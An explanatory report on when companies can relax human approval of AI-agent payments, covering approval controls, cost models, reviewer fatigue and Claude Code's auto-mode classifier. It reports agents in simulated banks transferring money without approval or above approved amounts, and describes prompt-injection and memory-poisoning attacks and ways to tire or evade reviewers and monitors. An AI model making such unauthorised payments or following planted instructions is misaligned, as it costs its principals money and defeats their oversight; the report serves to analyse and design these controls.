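# Relaxing human approval of payments made by AI agents

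## How a payment is approved, and what changes when an AI agent starts it

An agent-initiated payment is a payment for which an AI agent chooses the payee, amount or timing while acting for a person or an organisation. The agent is a language model with tools that let it read mail, look up records, fill in forms and, if someone has given it the means, move money. Companies use such agents to handle supplier invoices, buy from merchants and pay other software for small services. They usually begin with per-payment approval, under which a person must approve each payment before money moves. As the number of payments grows, people spend more time approving them, and the company has to decide whether it can stop requiring approval, for which payments, and on what evidence.

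In an ordinary company, human approval of a payment is one of several checks, and people tend to credit it with some of what the other checks accomplish.

### One invoice, from request to reconciliation

Suppose a company wants to buy twenty monitors at $300 each, for a total of $6,000. Most of the rules in this example come from *Accounts Payable*, part of the software company GitLab's public handbook.

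At GitLab, an employee first files a request. Finance staff check that the spending fits the budget, lawyers review the contract, and further approvers sign. The procurement team then releases a purchase order, a numbered document that fixes what the company will buy and at what price. Contracts above $5,000 generally need one. A new supplier must also enter its own bank details, because GitLab says that procurement staff entering them would breach its compliance guidelines under Sarbanes-Oxley, the US law on financial reporting.

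The monitors arrive, someone records the receipt, and the supplier sends an invoice. Accounts payable, the team that pays the bills, then compares the order, receipt and invoice in what is called a three-way match. According to AccountingCoach's *Accounts Payable Process*, the team schedules payment only when all three match. But they "almost never match", according to O'Reilly's *Accounts Payable Best Practices*, because prices or quantities differ somewhere. Companies therefore set tolerances. GitLab's is 10%, so an invoice for $6,500 would pass. One for $6,900 would go to the finance planning team, and at $8,000 accounts payable would refuse to process it until someone had changed the purchase order.

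Next, a person with authority for that amount approves the invoice. GitLab, for example, pays on Thursdays and includes only invoices fully approved by the end of Wednesday. In some companies, one employee loads the payments into the bank's system and another releases them. Afterwards, staff reconcile the accounts by comparing the bank statement with the company's books and the supplier's statement with their own records, and they follow up on any differences.

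### Authority limits and separation of duties

A delegation-of-authority limit is the largest sum that a role may commit. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that works on software security, sets out its limits in *Financial and Spending Authority*. Its executive director can approve up to $10,000 alone, and so could buy the monitors. Above that and up to $250,000, the treasurer or the board's chair must also approve, and anything larger needs a board vote. Related transactions count together, so nobody can avoid the second approval by splitting a $30,000 purchase into three.

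At Georgia Tech, a dean can let someone else approve payments but remains primarily responsible for them. That rule concerns human delegates, but it extends easily to an AI agent, which cannot be held responsible for a loss.

Separation of duties means that no single person or system may both set up and release a payment. The US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Federal Internal Control Standards* divides the work more finely, into authorising a transaction, processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling the assets. The University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual* forbids any one employee to issue the order, match the receipt, match the invoice and authorise the payment. A thief therefore needs an accomplice, though GAO concedes that the rule cannot stop two employees who collude.

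### Which steps the agent takes over

Vendors have started by automating the clerical steps in the middle of the process. The agent described in Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* monitors a mailbox, extracts the data from each PDF invoice, identifies the supplier and drafts an invoice record for a supervisor to review. Microsoft scheduled a preview of three-way matching for January 2026. If the supplier is new, the agent can create a record for it, but that record stays blocked until a person clears it, usually after phoning the supplier's finance department to verify the bank account. The agent does not post anything to the books. Microsoft tested its accuracy on 150 invoices and its safety on 240 cases, some with hostile instructions planted in the material the agent reads, but does not report pass rates.

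Other products help carry out the payment itself. The assistant in Oracle's *Payments Agent for Payment Options, Offers, and Execution* helps schedule and submit payment runs, but only after a user confirms, and it works within the company's existing approvals and separation of duties. In *AUTONOMOUS FINANCE*, SAP advertises an agent that handles payment requests from documents and emails and triggers the payments. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate accounts-payable agents for capturing invoices, validating them, checking for duplicates, proposing payments, executing payments and reconciling supplier statements.

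It is doubtful that a chain like that still separates duties. Two agents built on the same model and reading the same forged invoice may well make the same mistake, in which case the two names in the log represent about one check. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) separates duties more simply, by limiting what its invoice agent can do. The agent compares documents and prepares a proposal, but it cannot release payment above a threshold or change any supplier records.

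Some agent purchases have no approval chain. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) points out that an agent buying one database query from another company's software, for a few cents, cannot wait for a vendor account and an invoice. It adds that giving the agent an unconstrained corporate card or private key is unacceptable. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) similarly argues that the agent needs permission to spend, with limits on payee, purpose and payment method, rather than money of its own. These limits replace the purchase order as the way to settle in advance what the agent may buy. One such limit is the spending cap, which restricts the amount or number of payments and is enforced by the payment system, so the agent cannot override it. Permission can also be set out in a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised.

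### Four kinds of wrong payment

A payment can have the wrong payee or amount, or fall outside the agent's authority. It can also be within that authority but not what the principal (the person or company the agent acts for) wanted, or a fraudster may have induced it. An approver who sees a payee, an amount and an attached invoice can readily notice some of these problems but can hardly detect others.

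The best recent evidence on the first two comes from simulated banks. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four current models on 50 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7.

A reviewer can easily spot a wrong amount, such as $60,000 on a $6,000 order, when there is a figure to compare it with. Many of the errors in Bank-World were harder to spot. In one task the agents had to divide $40,000 among three partners, and every attempt paid out exactly $40,000. But Gemini in all eight attempts and Grok in seven gave one partner $165 too much and the other two too little, apparently because they left a $275 receivable out of the calculation. An approver who checked only the total would have approved the payments. In another task, 27 of 32 attempts charged a customer twice for the same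 fees, once by deducting them from refunds and again by collecting them separately. Each entry looks reasonable alone, so a person approving entries one at a time might not notice the double charge.

Agents also commonly made payments they had no authority to make. On nine tasks that required approval before a transfer, Rupawalla found that 41 of the 255 attempts that moved money did so without approval or in an amount other than the approved one. None of the 41 were Grok's. In one attempt, Gemini read that its revised request was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, although only $43,650 had been approved. The tasks were hard and the setting artificial, so the 16% rate does not estimate how often this would happen with plain supplier invoices. The simulated banks evidently let the transfers through, so the approval requirement was an instruction to the agent that the payment system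 did not enforce. A person at an approval screen can compare an amount with a limit if the screen shows both, but cannot stop a payment that never reaches the screen.

Even when a payment does reach a human reviewer, the reviewer can be misled. In an equipment-financing task, Opus paid two suppliers $19,200 and $13,600 in five of eight attempts, although it was authorized to pay only instalments of $6,720 and $4,760. The larger sums were the full balances still owing, so a reviewer who looked up the balances would have found that they matched the payments.

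Authorised but unwanted payments are harder to study, because the records contain nothing wrong. An agent might renew a software subscription that the department had decided to drop, or pay an invoice three weeks early to earn a discount in a month when the treasurer needs the cash. Oracle's assistant weighs early-payment discounts against the cost of paying sooner, using system defaults if the company has not supplied its own terms, so an agent that could act on such a calculation alone might plausibly make the second mistake. Whether human approval catches these errors depends heavily on who the approver is, since an accounts payable clerk would approve either payment, while the budget holder or the treasurer would probably object.

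The approval screen is weakest against fraud, because the approver looks at the same forged evidence that misled the agent. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists attacks peculiar to agents: deceptive prompts that make an agent use its tools against its owner, impersonation of an agent, and false data planted in an agent's memory. The older trick of a genuine-looking invoice with a new bank account works on both people and agents. A phone call to a number the company already had would expose it, but an approver with forty items in a queue is unlikely to make one. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, add two cases that even an attentive approver could not catch at the screen. The payee's account may change after the approval, or the file that goes to the bank may differ from what the approver saw. Their company sells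 a remedy for both, so their account of the problem's urgency calls for some caution.

Any decision to relax approval involves two rates. The error rate is the share of an agent's proposed payments that should not go ahead as proposed. The catch rate is the share of those wrong payments that a human or automated reviewer stops. Given the differences above, a single catch rate for human review hides how much it varies by type of error, since the same person might stop most gross overpayments but hardly any convincing frauds.

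### The arrangements a company can choose from

| Arrangement | What the agent may do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Agent drafts only | Prepare invoices and proposals, with no access to the payment system | Sets up and releases every payment |
| Per-payment approval | Set up payments | Approves each one before money moves |
| Approval above a threshold | Pay alone up to a fixed amount | Approves anything larger |
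| Sampling review | Pay alone | Checks a random fraction of payments |
| Standing authority with exceptions | Pay alone within stated limits | Sets the limits in advance and decides the cases that fall outside them |

Companies can combine these arrangements, for instance by requiring human approval for payments above a threshold and reviewing a sample of those below it. Promoting an agent means moving it to an arrangement with less human approval, and demoting it means moving it back.

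Microsoft's agent only produces drafts. Oracle's is close to per-payment approval, but one confirmation may cover a whole payment run, which is a weaker check than approving each payment separately. Blackburn and colleagues describe standing authority, under which the agent pays without human approval unless the payment involves a new payee, a changed destination, a higher value or an irreversible payment method. In those cases, a person must approve that exact transaction.

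Someone has to define an exception precisely enough for software to apply it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which the agent escalates to a person if its probability of success *p* is below a threshold τ, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds an autonomous spending limit *B*. The first condition can miss a good forgery, because the forgery can leave *p* high. The same text counts purchases as irreversible, so under the second condition every payment escalates and *B* has no effect. To make the rule useful, a company has to sort its payments by how far it can undo them.

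An approval rule must also specify what happens when nobody answers. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), an approval request that times out ends the action or leaves it on hold. OWASP gives the chair and treasurer 72 hours to refuse a payment within its limits, and treats silence as approval. Both are human checks before payment, but when reviewers are too busy to answer, payments awaiting approval are blocked under UPA and go through under OWASP's rule.

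### Checking before or after, and whether the money can come back

GAO distinguishes preventive controls, which act before an unwanted event, from detective controls, which find the event afterwards in time to correct it. It tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally more cost-efficient. Whether that holds for thousands of small payments depends on how much each check costs. A check after payment can help recover the money if someone acts quickly. It also shows the agent's error rate, which is useful even when the money can't be recovered.

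How much money a payer can realistically recover depends on the payment method. With a card, the payer can dispute a charge through the bank that issued it, often for weeks or months, and the bank can take the money back from the merchant. The usual grounds are that the goods never came or that someone used the card without permission. A company that gave its agent the card and received what the agent ordered has a weak case on either ground.

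A bank transfer is harder to undo. Some systems let the sender reverse a duplicate or a wrong amount within a few days, but once a wire has reached the recipient's account, getting the money back mostly depends on the recipient's cooperation or a court. Britain makes an exception for scams. According to Freshfields, the sending payment firm must in most cases reimburse a consumer who was tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000, and splits the cost equally with the receiving firm. Regulators might extend this approach to payments made by agents, but so far that is only a possibility, and a company paying its suppliers shouldn't rely on it.

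Stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers aim to hold them at a fixed value such as one dollar, offer the least recourse. A transfer settles on a blockchain within seconds or minutes, and no bank can reverse it. An issuer can sometimes freeze tokens, but the payer ordinarily gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. This hardly matters for purchases of a few cents, as long as a spending cap limits the total.

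The payee matters about as much as the method. A regular supplier that receives $600 too much will normally return it or credit the next invoice, even after a wire, but a fraudster will have emptied the account by the time anyone reconciles the payments. So a company can often wait to check a modest payment to a long-standing supplier's known account until after it is sent. It needs to check a first transfer to a new account before the money leaves, even if the amount is within the limit.

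## What a human check costs, and when it is worth paying for

Requiring human approval takes up a person's time and sometimes delays or blocks a payment that should have gone through. Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on how much loss it prevents, which a company can estimate separately for each type of payment.

### The break-even rule

Multiplying the error rate *e* by the loss per wrong payment *L* gives the average loss per payment when nobody checks. A reviewer prevents only the part that he or she catches, so the catch rate *c* comes in as well. A check is worth making when

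*e* × *c* × *L* > *r* + *d* + *w*

Here *r* is the cost of the reviewer's time, *d* the cost of delay and *w* the cost of wrongly refused payments, each averaged over all payments reviewed. *L* excludes any money recovered and is often far smaller than the payment. For example, a company that pays $6,600 on a $6,000 order loses at most $600.

Suppose a review takes three minutes from someone who costs the company $60 an hour, so *r* is $3, and 1 payment in 500 is wrong. This example leaves out delay and wrong refusals for now. If reviewers catch every wrong payment, the company spends $1,500 on 500 reviews to stop one, so reviewing breaks even when a wrong payment loses the company $1,500. If they catch half, stopping one takes 1,000 reviews and the break-even loss is $3,000. In a controlled test with the coding agent Claude Code, human approvers caught 13.6% of dangerous actions. At that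 rate, the break-even loss is about $11,000.

A five-cent data purchase is far below all of these figures. The review costs sixty times as much as the purchase, so it would lose money even if the agent were always wrong and the reviewer caught every error. The realistic danger is that an agent stuck in a loop could buy the same data 100,000 times and spend $5,000. A spending cap of, say, $20 a day limits that loss without using any reviewer time.

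If a mistaken $50,000 transfer could not be recovered, a $3 review is worth paying for even with the weakest reviewer. At an error rate of 1 in 500, the average loss is $100 per transfer, and the review prevents $100, $50 or $13.60 of it at catch rates of 100%, 50% and 13.6%. A better check may be worth more. If a fifteen-minute phone call to the payee costs $15 and catches 90% of wrong transfers, it costs $12 more than the review and prevents $76.40 more in losses than the weakest reviewer would. If the $50,000 instead goes to a long-standing supplier and the company would recover 95% of any mistaken payment, the net loss per error falls to $2,500 and the average loss per transfer to $5. The three-minute review is then worth its $3 cost only if reviewers catch more than 60% of errors.

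### Delay and wrong refusals

Delay costs the most when an invoice carries a discount for early payment. Under "2/10 net 30" terms, the buyer can take 2% off by paying within ten days and otherwise owes the full amount within thirty. In *Why Benchmark Your AP Performance?*, a presentation for the accounts-payable training body IOFM, Scheer (2026) equates this to an annual return of about 37%. On a $6,000 invoice, a company that misses the discount pays $120 more. It also keeps $5,880 for another twenty days, which is worth about $26 at 8% interest, so its net loss is $94. If waiting for approval makes it miss one such discount in twenty, *d* is $4.70 per invoice, which is more than the cost of the reviewer's time.

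Many companies don't try for the discount, though. *AP in 2026* (Bartolini, 2026) reports a survey of 194 managers in accounts payable and related departments, run by the research firm Ardent Partners and sponsored by the payments company Bottomline. Only 19% reported paying early to get discounts, while 61% reported paying when invoices fall due or later. For those companies, a two-day wait for approval costs nothing if the invoice isn't due for another week. Even so, 48% named slow approvals as a leading problem, so presumably the waits often run past the due date or annoy people in other ways.

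An agent in the middle of a task is less able to wait for approval. If it needs to buy a market report to continue, and an analyst who costs $60 an hour is waiting for the result, a ten-minute delay costs $10 regardless of the report's price.

Wrong refusals add up because nearly all the payments are good, 499 of every 500 in the example. A reviewer who wrongly refuses 1% of the good payments turns away about five of them for every wrong payment in the queue. If the reviewer catches half of the wrong payments, about ten good payments are refused for every wrong one stopped. If each wrong refusal costs $40 in staff time to sort out with the supplier, *w* is about $0.40 per payment reviewed.

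With all three costs included, reviewing such a discounted invoice costs $8.10 instead of $3. At a 50% catch rate, the break-even loss rises from $3,000 to $8,100, which is more than the $6,000 invoice. Most of the increase comes from missed discounts, so the company should try moving these invoices to the front of the queue before dropping the review.

### What companies actually spend

The $3 is hard to judge against published benchmarks because they cover the whole job of processing an invoice. The largest sample is in APQC's *Total cost to perform the process "process accounts payable (AP)" per invoice*, with a median of $6.00 across 4,821 companies. APQC, a nonprofit that compares business processes between companies, includes eleven activities in that figure, including approving payments, resolving exceptions, answering suppliers' questions and keeping records. A company that stopped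 approving payments would therefore save only part of the $6.

Bartolini's average for 2026 is higher, at $9.90, and nearly the same as the $9.84 for 2025 in Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026). A few companies with very high costs can raise an average well above the median, which may explain some of the gap with APQC. The fifth of companies that Ardent Partners ranks as cheapest and fastest spend 79% less per invoice than the rest, so costs do vary widely.

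Scheer rates a cost of $2 or less per invoice as excellent for companies that sell products and have automated their processing. A company at that level can't be spending $3 to approve every invoice. It must approve faster, approve fewer invoices, or leave the time of approving managers in other departments out of its figure. Scheer also warns that a low cost per invoice can mean that staff push more invoices through with less scrutiny, in which case the company may have reduced *r* by lowering *c*.

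It is also hard to tell how much of the time taken to pay an invoice is due to approval. In APQC's *Cycle time in days from receipt of invoice until payment is transmitted*, the median is 15 calendar days across 2,226 companies, but that includes any days when a company holds on to its cash. Ardent Partners' average time to process an invoice rose from 8.2 days in 2025 to 11.6 in 2026, though a change in who answered the survey could explain some of that large increase.

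APQC's *Percentage of total annual number of disbursements processed which are duplicate or erroneous* has a median of 1.5% across 1,686 companies, more than seven times the 1 in 500 in the example. At that rate, and again counting only reviewer time, a $3 review breaks even when each error costs $200 if reviewers catch every error, or about $1,470 if they catch 13.6%. But these payments went out despite whatever checks the companies already had, so another reviewer looking at the same documents might catch few of them. The figure also doesn't apply to AI agents, so a company has to estimate its agent's error rate by sampling the agent's own payments.

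### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories face a similar decision about whether to inspect parts from suppliers. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for this in *Out of the Crisis* (1986), and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) works through the rule. Let *p* be the fraction of parts that are defective, *k*₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and *k*₂ the cost of repairing the finished product if a defective part gets in. If *p* is below *k*₁/*k*₂, it is cheapest to inspect nothing, and if *p* is above it, to inspect everything. Inspecting only some of the parts is never cheapest, because every part has the same chance of being defective, so if inspecting one saves money on average, inspecting the others does too.

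In Deming's manufacturing example, a television maker pays $0.30 to test a circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing breaks even when 1 circuit in 100 is defective. Only 15 in 100,000 are, so by testing them all the company wastes about $0.30 on each circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with sixty. In his department store example, which is closer to payments, checking a transaction costs $0.25 and correcting a mistake later costs $500, so checking breaks even when 1 transaction in 2,000 is wrong. The actual rate is 1 in 1,000, so the store should check every transaction.

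Deming's rule is the break-even rule when the inspector catches every mistake and delays and wrong refusals cost nothing. Assuming that a person reading a screen catches every mistake is a strong assumption. If the store's checkers catch half the mistakes, the break-even rate doubles to 1 in 1,000 and checking only just pays for itself. If they catch 13.6%, the rate rises to about 1 in 270 and the store should stop checking.

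Deming also assumed that the parts are all of one kind and that a test of the finished product reveals every defect. Payments vary far more than circuits do, so a company would have to apply the rule separately to, say, repeat invoices under $1,000 and first payments to new suppliers. Reconciliation, the nearest thing to a final test, does not reveal payments that were authorised but unwanted.

### When all-or-none goes wrong

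The rule works only if the error rate is known and stable. SPC for Excel cautions that even under "no inspection" a buyer must inspect enough to know that the supplier's process remains in statistical control, meaning that its defect rate varies only by chance. An agent's error rate could change overnight after a model update or a change in a supplier's invoice format, and a company that had stopped checking would find out late. Baudin (2017) describes a workable compromise in which a buyer accepts parts from trusted suppliers without inspection but inspects everything from new or untrusted ones until quality improves.

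Errors by software also tend to repeat. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. A vendor's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. The overcharge is at most about 8,300 rupees per order, which might not justify a check, but a reviewer who caught it on the first order would also prevent it on the other thirty-nine. Someone comparing one order in ten with market prices would probably find the problem around the tenth order. So checking a sample can be worthwhile even when checking every order isn't.

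Their cost model allows for this. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *h* the average harm from one unreviewed action, and β a measure of how strongly errors spread. The cost per action is then

*T*(*a*) = *r*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + β*a*)

When β is zero, the company should review either every action or none. When β is above zero and *h* is below *r*, the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is (*r* − *h*)/(2β*h*), or all of them if that exceeds 1. For example, if a review costs $3 and β is 1.5, the company should leave 78% of actions unreviewed when the average harm is $0.90, 8% when it is $2.40, and none when it is $3 or more. Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated these parameters, so the numbers are only illustrations. The model also assumes that reviewers catch every harmful action. Real reviewers would miss some, which would weaken the case for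 reviewing.

Rare, large losses cause a different problem because a company's own records may not show them. Suppose that 1 payment in 20,000 goes to a fraudster and loses $400,000. The average loss is $20 per payment, which would justify a $3 review that caught more than 15% of such frauds. But a company that examined 1,000 past payments would have a 95% chance of finding no fraud, and might estimate the loss at zero. To estimate such losses, it has to rely on the experience of other companies and its bank.

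Checks don't deter the agent, but they may also deter people from sending it false invoices. The formula leaves this out because it treats the error rate as fixed. Suppose 1 invoice in 500 is wrong while suppliers expect a review, 1 in 200 would be wrong if they learned there was none, and each wrong payment loses $1,000. If a $3 review catches half of the wrong invoices, it prevents only $1 of loss per payment under the formula, so the company drops it. The average loss per payment then rises from $1 to $5, which means the review was worth keeping. Random checks might deter nearly as well for less money, provided suppliers can't predict them. With a published threshold, suppliers can avoid review by keeping invoices just below it.

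### Spending limited attention

The catch rate probably falls as a reviewer sees more payments, though this section has so far treated it as constant. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people who review code written by AI agents. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points over time, the rate rose for 65% and fell for the rest. Better code could explain some of the shift, but an analysis of the effort reviewers put into their comments pointed more towards habituation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working on users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

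Careful people may skim too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats skimming as a rational response when the consequences of a missed defect seem remote. It also notes that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about people reviewing an AI's suggestions apply to autonomous actions. Evidence from programming is an even weaker guide to payments, because a payment reviewer may have an order to compare with the invoice.

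If reviewers become less attentive as volume grows, having them check fewer payments can prevent more loss. Suppose a reviewer has five hours a day to check 180 payments of $100 and 20 of $20,000. One in 500 of each is wrong, and the company recovers none of that money. Without review, the company loses an average of $36 a day on the small payments and $800 on the large ones. The catch rates below are assumptions.

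| | Approve all 200 | Approve only the 20 large ones |
|---|---|---|
| Time available per payment | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Catch rate | 15% | 60% |
| Loss prevented on small payments | $5.40 | $0 |
| Loss prevented on large payments | $120.00 | $480.00 |
| Total prevented per day | $125.40 | $480.00 |

The result holds even with a smaller improvement. Since small payments account for only 4% of the possible loss, leaving them unchecked prevents more loss overall once the catch rate on large payments passes 16%. Even if small payments went wrong ten times as often, having a person check every payment would prevent only $174 of loss a day. The result would change if a fraudster could drain the account through small payments, so the company needs a cap on their total.

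Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the same trade-off with 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of requests exceeds a set capacity. Each request beyond that lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when every action was sent for review, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions, chosen by a risk score, were sent. The simulation involved no human reviewers, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue.

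Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to tire the reviewer. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When it sent 26%, the attacker had to add about 100 before the attack succeeded at all. Someone could similarly try to get a forged invoice approved by hiding it in a batch of trivial genuine ones.

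A company with too few reviewers should rank checks by the loss they prevent per minute. Suppose that a ten-minute phone call about a changed bank account catches 90% of frauds, that 1 change in 200 is fraudulent, and that each fraud loses $20,000. The call prevents an average loss of $90, or $9 a minute. Suppose also that 1 in 500 invoices from a regular supplier contains a $1,000 error, and that a three-minute check catches half of these errors. That check prevents about $0.33 a minute, which is less than the $1 a minute it costs to pay a reviewer $60 an hour. If reviewers don't have time to make all the calls, each minute they spend on the regular invoice gives up the $9 in losses that a minute of calling would have prevented.

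*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, by level of risk. When requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The paper also recommends putting known errors in the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. These planted payments must be blocked from going out even if a reviewer approves them. Without such a test, a company is guessing at *c*, and the earlier examples show that a wrong guess can move the break-even loss from $1,500 to $11,000.

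Darapaneni and colleagues limit the total budget using Gordon and Loeb's result from information security that spending on protection should not exceed about 37% of the expected loss. The result assumes that each extra dollar of protection achieves less than the one before. That may be true of a whole programme of controls, but the 37% limit is a poor test for a single check. A $3 review that prevents all of a $4 expected loss is worth doing, although it costs 75% of that loss.

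### Ruin, audit and accountability

A finance director might object that average loss is the wrong measure because it doesn't account for the risk of a loss that could bankrupt the company, auditors' requirements, or the need for someone to be accountable for each payment.

The objection is right about losses that could ruin a company. Suppose a company with $60,000 in the bank makes 250 transfers of $50,000 in a year as money comes in, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going irrecoverably to a thief. The average loss is only $5 per transfer, but the company has about a 2.5% chance each year of losing most of its cash. A company with $60 million could absorb that loss, but this one might not survive it, so it should count such a loss at well above $50,000 or refuse to run the risk at all. Ordinary approval is still inadequate, because a reviewer who catches 13.6% of thefts lowers the yearly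 risk only to about 2.1%, while a phone call that catches 90% lowers it to about 0.25%. Limiting how much the agent can send without that call therefore protects the company more than having a person approve every invoice.

Audit and legal requirements are better treated as fixed constraints than as part of the calculation. Darapaneni and colleagues do this by setting the unreviewed share to zero, whatever the cost, where the law requires a person to review an action. A company can do the same for payments that its lender, its auditor or its own separation of duties requires a person to release, and apply the break-even rule to the rest. It can still work out what each requirement costs. If one of its own requirements costs $40,000 a year in reviewer time to prevent $2,000 of losses, the company has a reason to ask its auditor whether another control would do.

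Accountability doesn't require someone to approve each payment either. Georgia Tech lets a dean delegate approval, but the dean keeps the primary responsibility. Similarly, a manager can be responsible for a payment limit and for the checks on a sample of payments. Someone who approves 200 payments a day at ninety seconds each is named as the approver of all of them but has probably examined few closely. Accountability is lost, however, if the company drops the approvals and makes nobody responsible for the limit. The company should name that person before it drops the approvals, because individual payments will then no longer carry an approver's name.

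## Claude Code: a test of whether people who approve each action catch the dangerous ones

The 13.6% catch rate in the earlier examples comes from Claude Code, a tool made by the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until recently, it normally needed the user's approval before running a command or changing a file, much as a payment system requires someone to release each invoice. Anthropic's data on how users responded are the largest published record of people approving an AI agent's actions one at a time. Nobody seems to have published comparable data for payments.

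Anthropic used the data to justify asking users for approval less often. In August 2026 it made "auto mode", in which software decides whether each command may run, the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

### One dangerous command per session

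Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the main experiment. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

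The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Keeping a person behind the software as a second check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. A person would also have had to answer every prompt.

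Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the usual evidence for approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering many similar requests. The evidence is imperfect because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates describe different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have approved requests quickly from the start.

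The 17% catch rate is arguably the more worrying one, because those testers had seen few prompts, so fatigue can't be the main reason they missed so many dangerous commands. Giving a reviewer only large payments to check therefore probably wouldn't be enough to produce the 60% catch rate assumed earlier. The reviewer would also have to use the extra time to compare each payment with something.

### Small prompts and whole plans

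Anthropic found that people approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. This rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of requests if 499 of every 500 were fine. The evidence that many approvals are careless comes from the experiment, where the right answer was known to be "no".

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes how the agent intends to do a task, which gives the user something to disagree with. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous actions, since many of those who rejected a plan presumably just wanted the work done differently.

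One experiment provides some support for asking people to check an agent's work at a few well-chosen points. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes, checking either only at the end or also at intermediate points. A model chose those points based on how long checking and redoing work would take. Tasks took 13.5% less time with the intermediate checks, and 81% of participants preferred them. The study measured time spent on tasks that people eventually got right, so it provides little evidence about dangerous actions that nobody notices.

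For payments, the equivalent of a plan might be a summary showing that the week's run has forty invoices totalling $84,000, that two go to bank accounts that have changed since the last payment, and that one is 30% above that supplier's usual amount. A person can question those three invoices. Showing only the total would be worse than forty separate prompts, because it would hide the changed accounts.

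Users who tire of prompts also find ways to avoid them. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A company that insists on approving every payment can expect similar workarounds, such as a manager giving an assistant the password and telling them to approve every payment.

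### Software as a substitute approver

Auto mode applies fixed rules first, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. The rules allow tools that only read information, commands that the user has specifically approved, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can usually undo. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block the action.

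The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model examines the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker may have written them.

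When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it stops.

Anthropic published error rates for this system in March 2026. On 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of bad actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The full system missed only nine cases, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

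If the classifier also blocked 0.4% of good payments in a queue where one payment in 500 was wrong, it would block about two good payments for every wrong one in the queue. The reviewer in the earlier example, who refused 1% of good payments, would refuse about five.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have asked the agent to tidy a set of proposed code changes without saying it was allowed to overwrite the code's shared history. Similarly, a payment agent told to "settle things with the printers" could pay a disputed invoice in full, and a classifier might wrongly treat the payment as covered by the instruction.

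Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve each action by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

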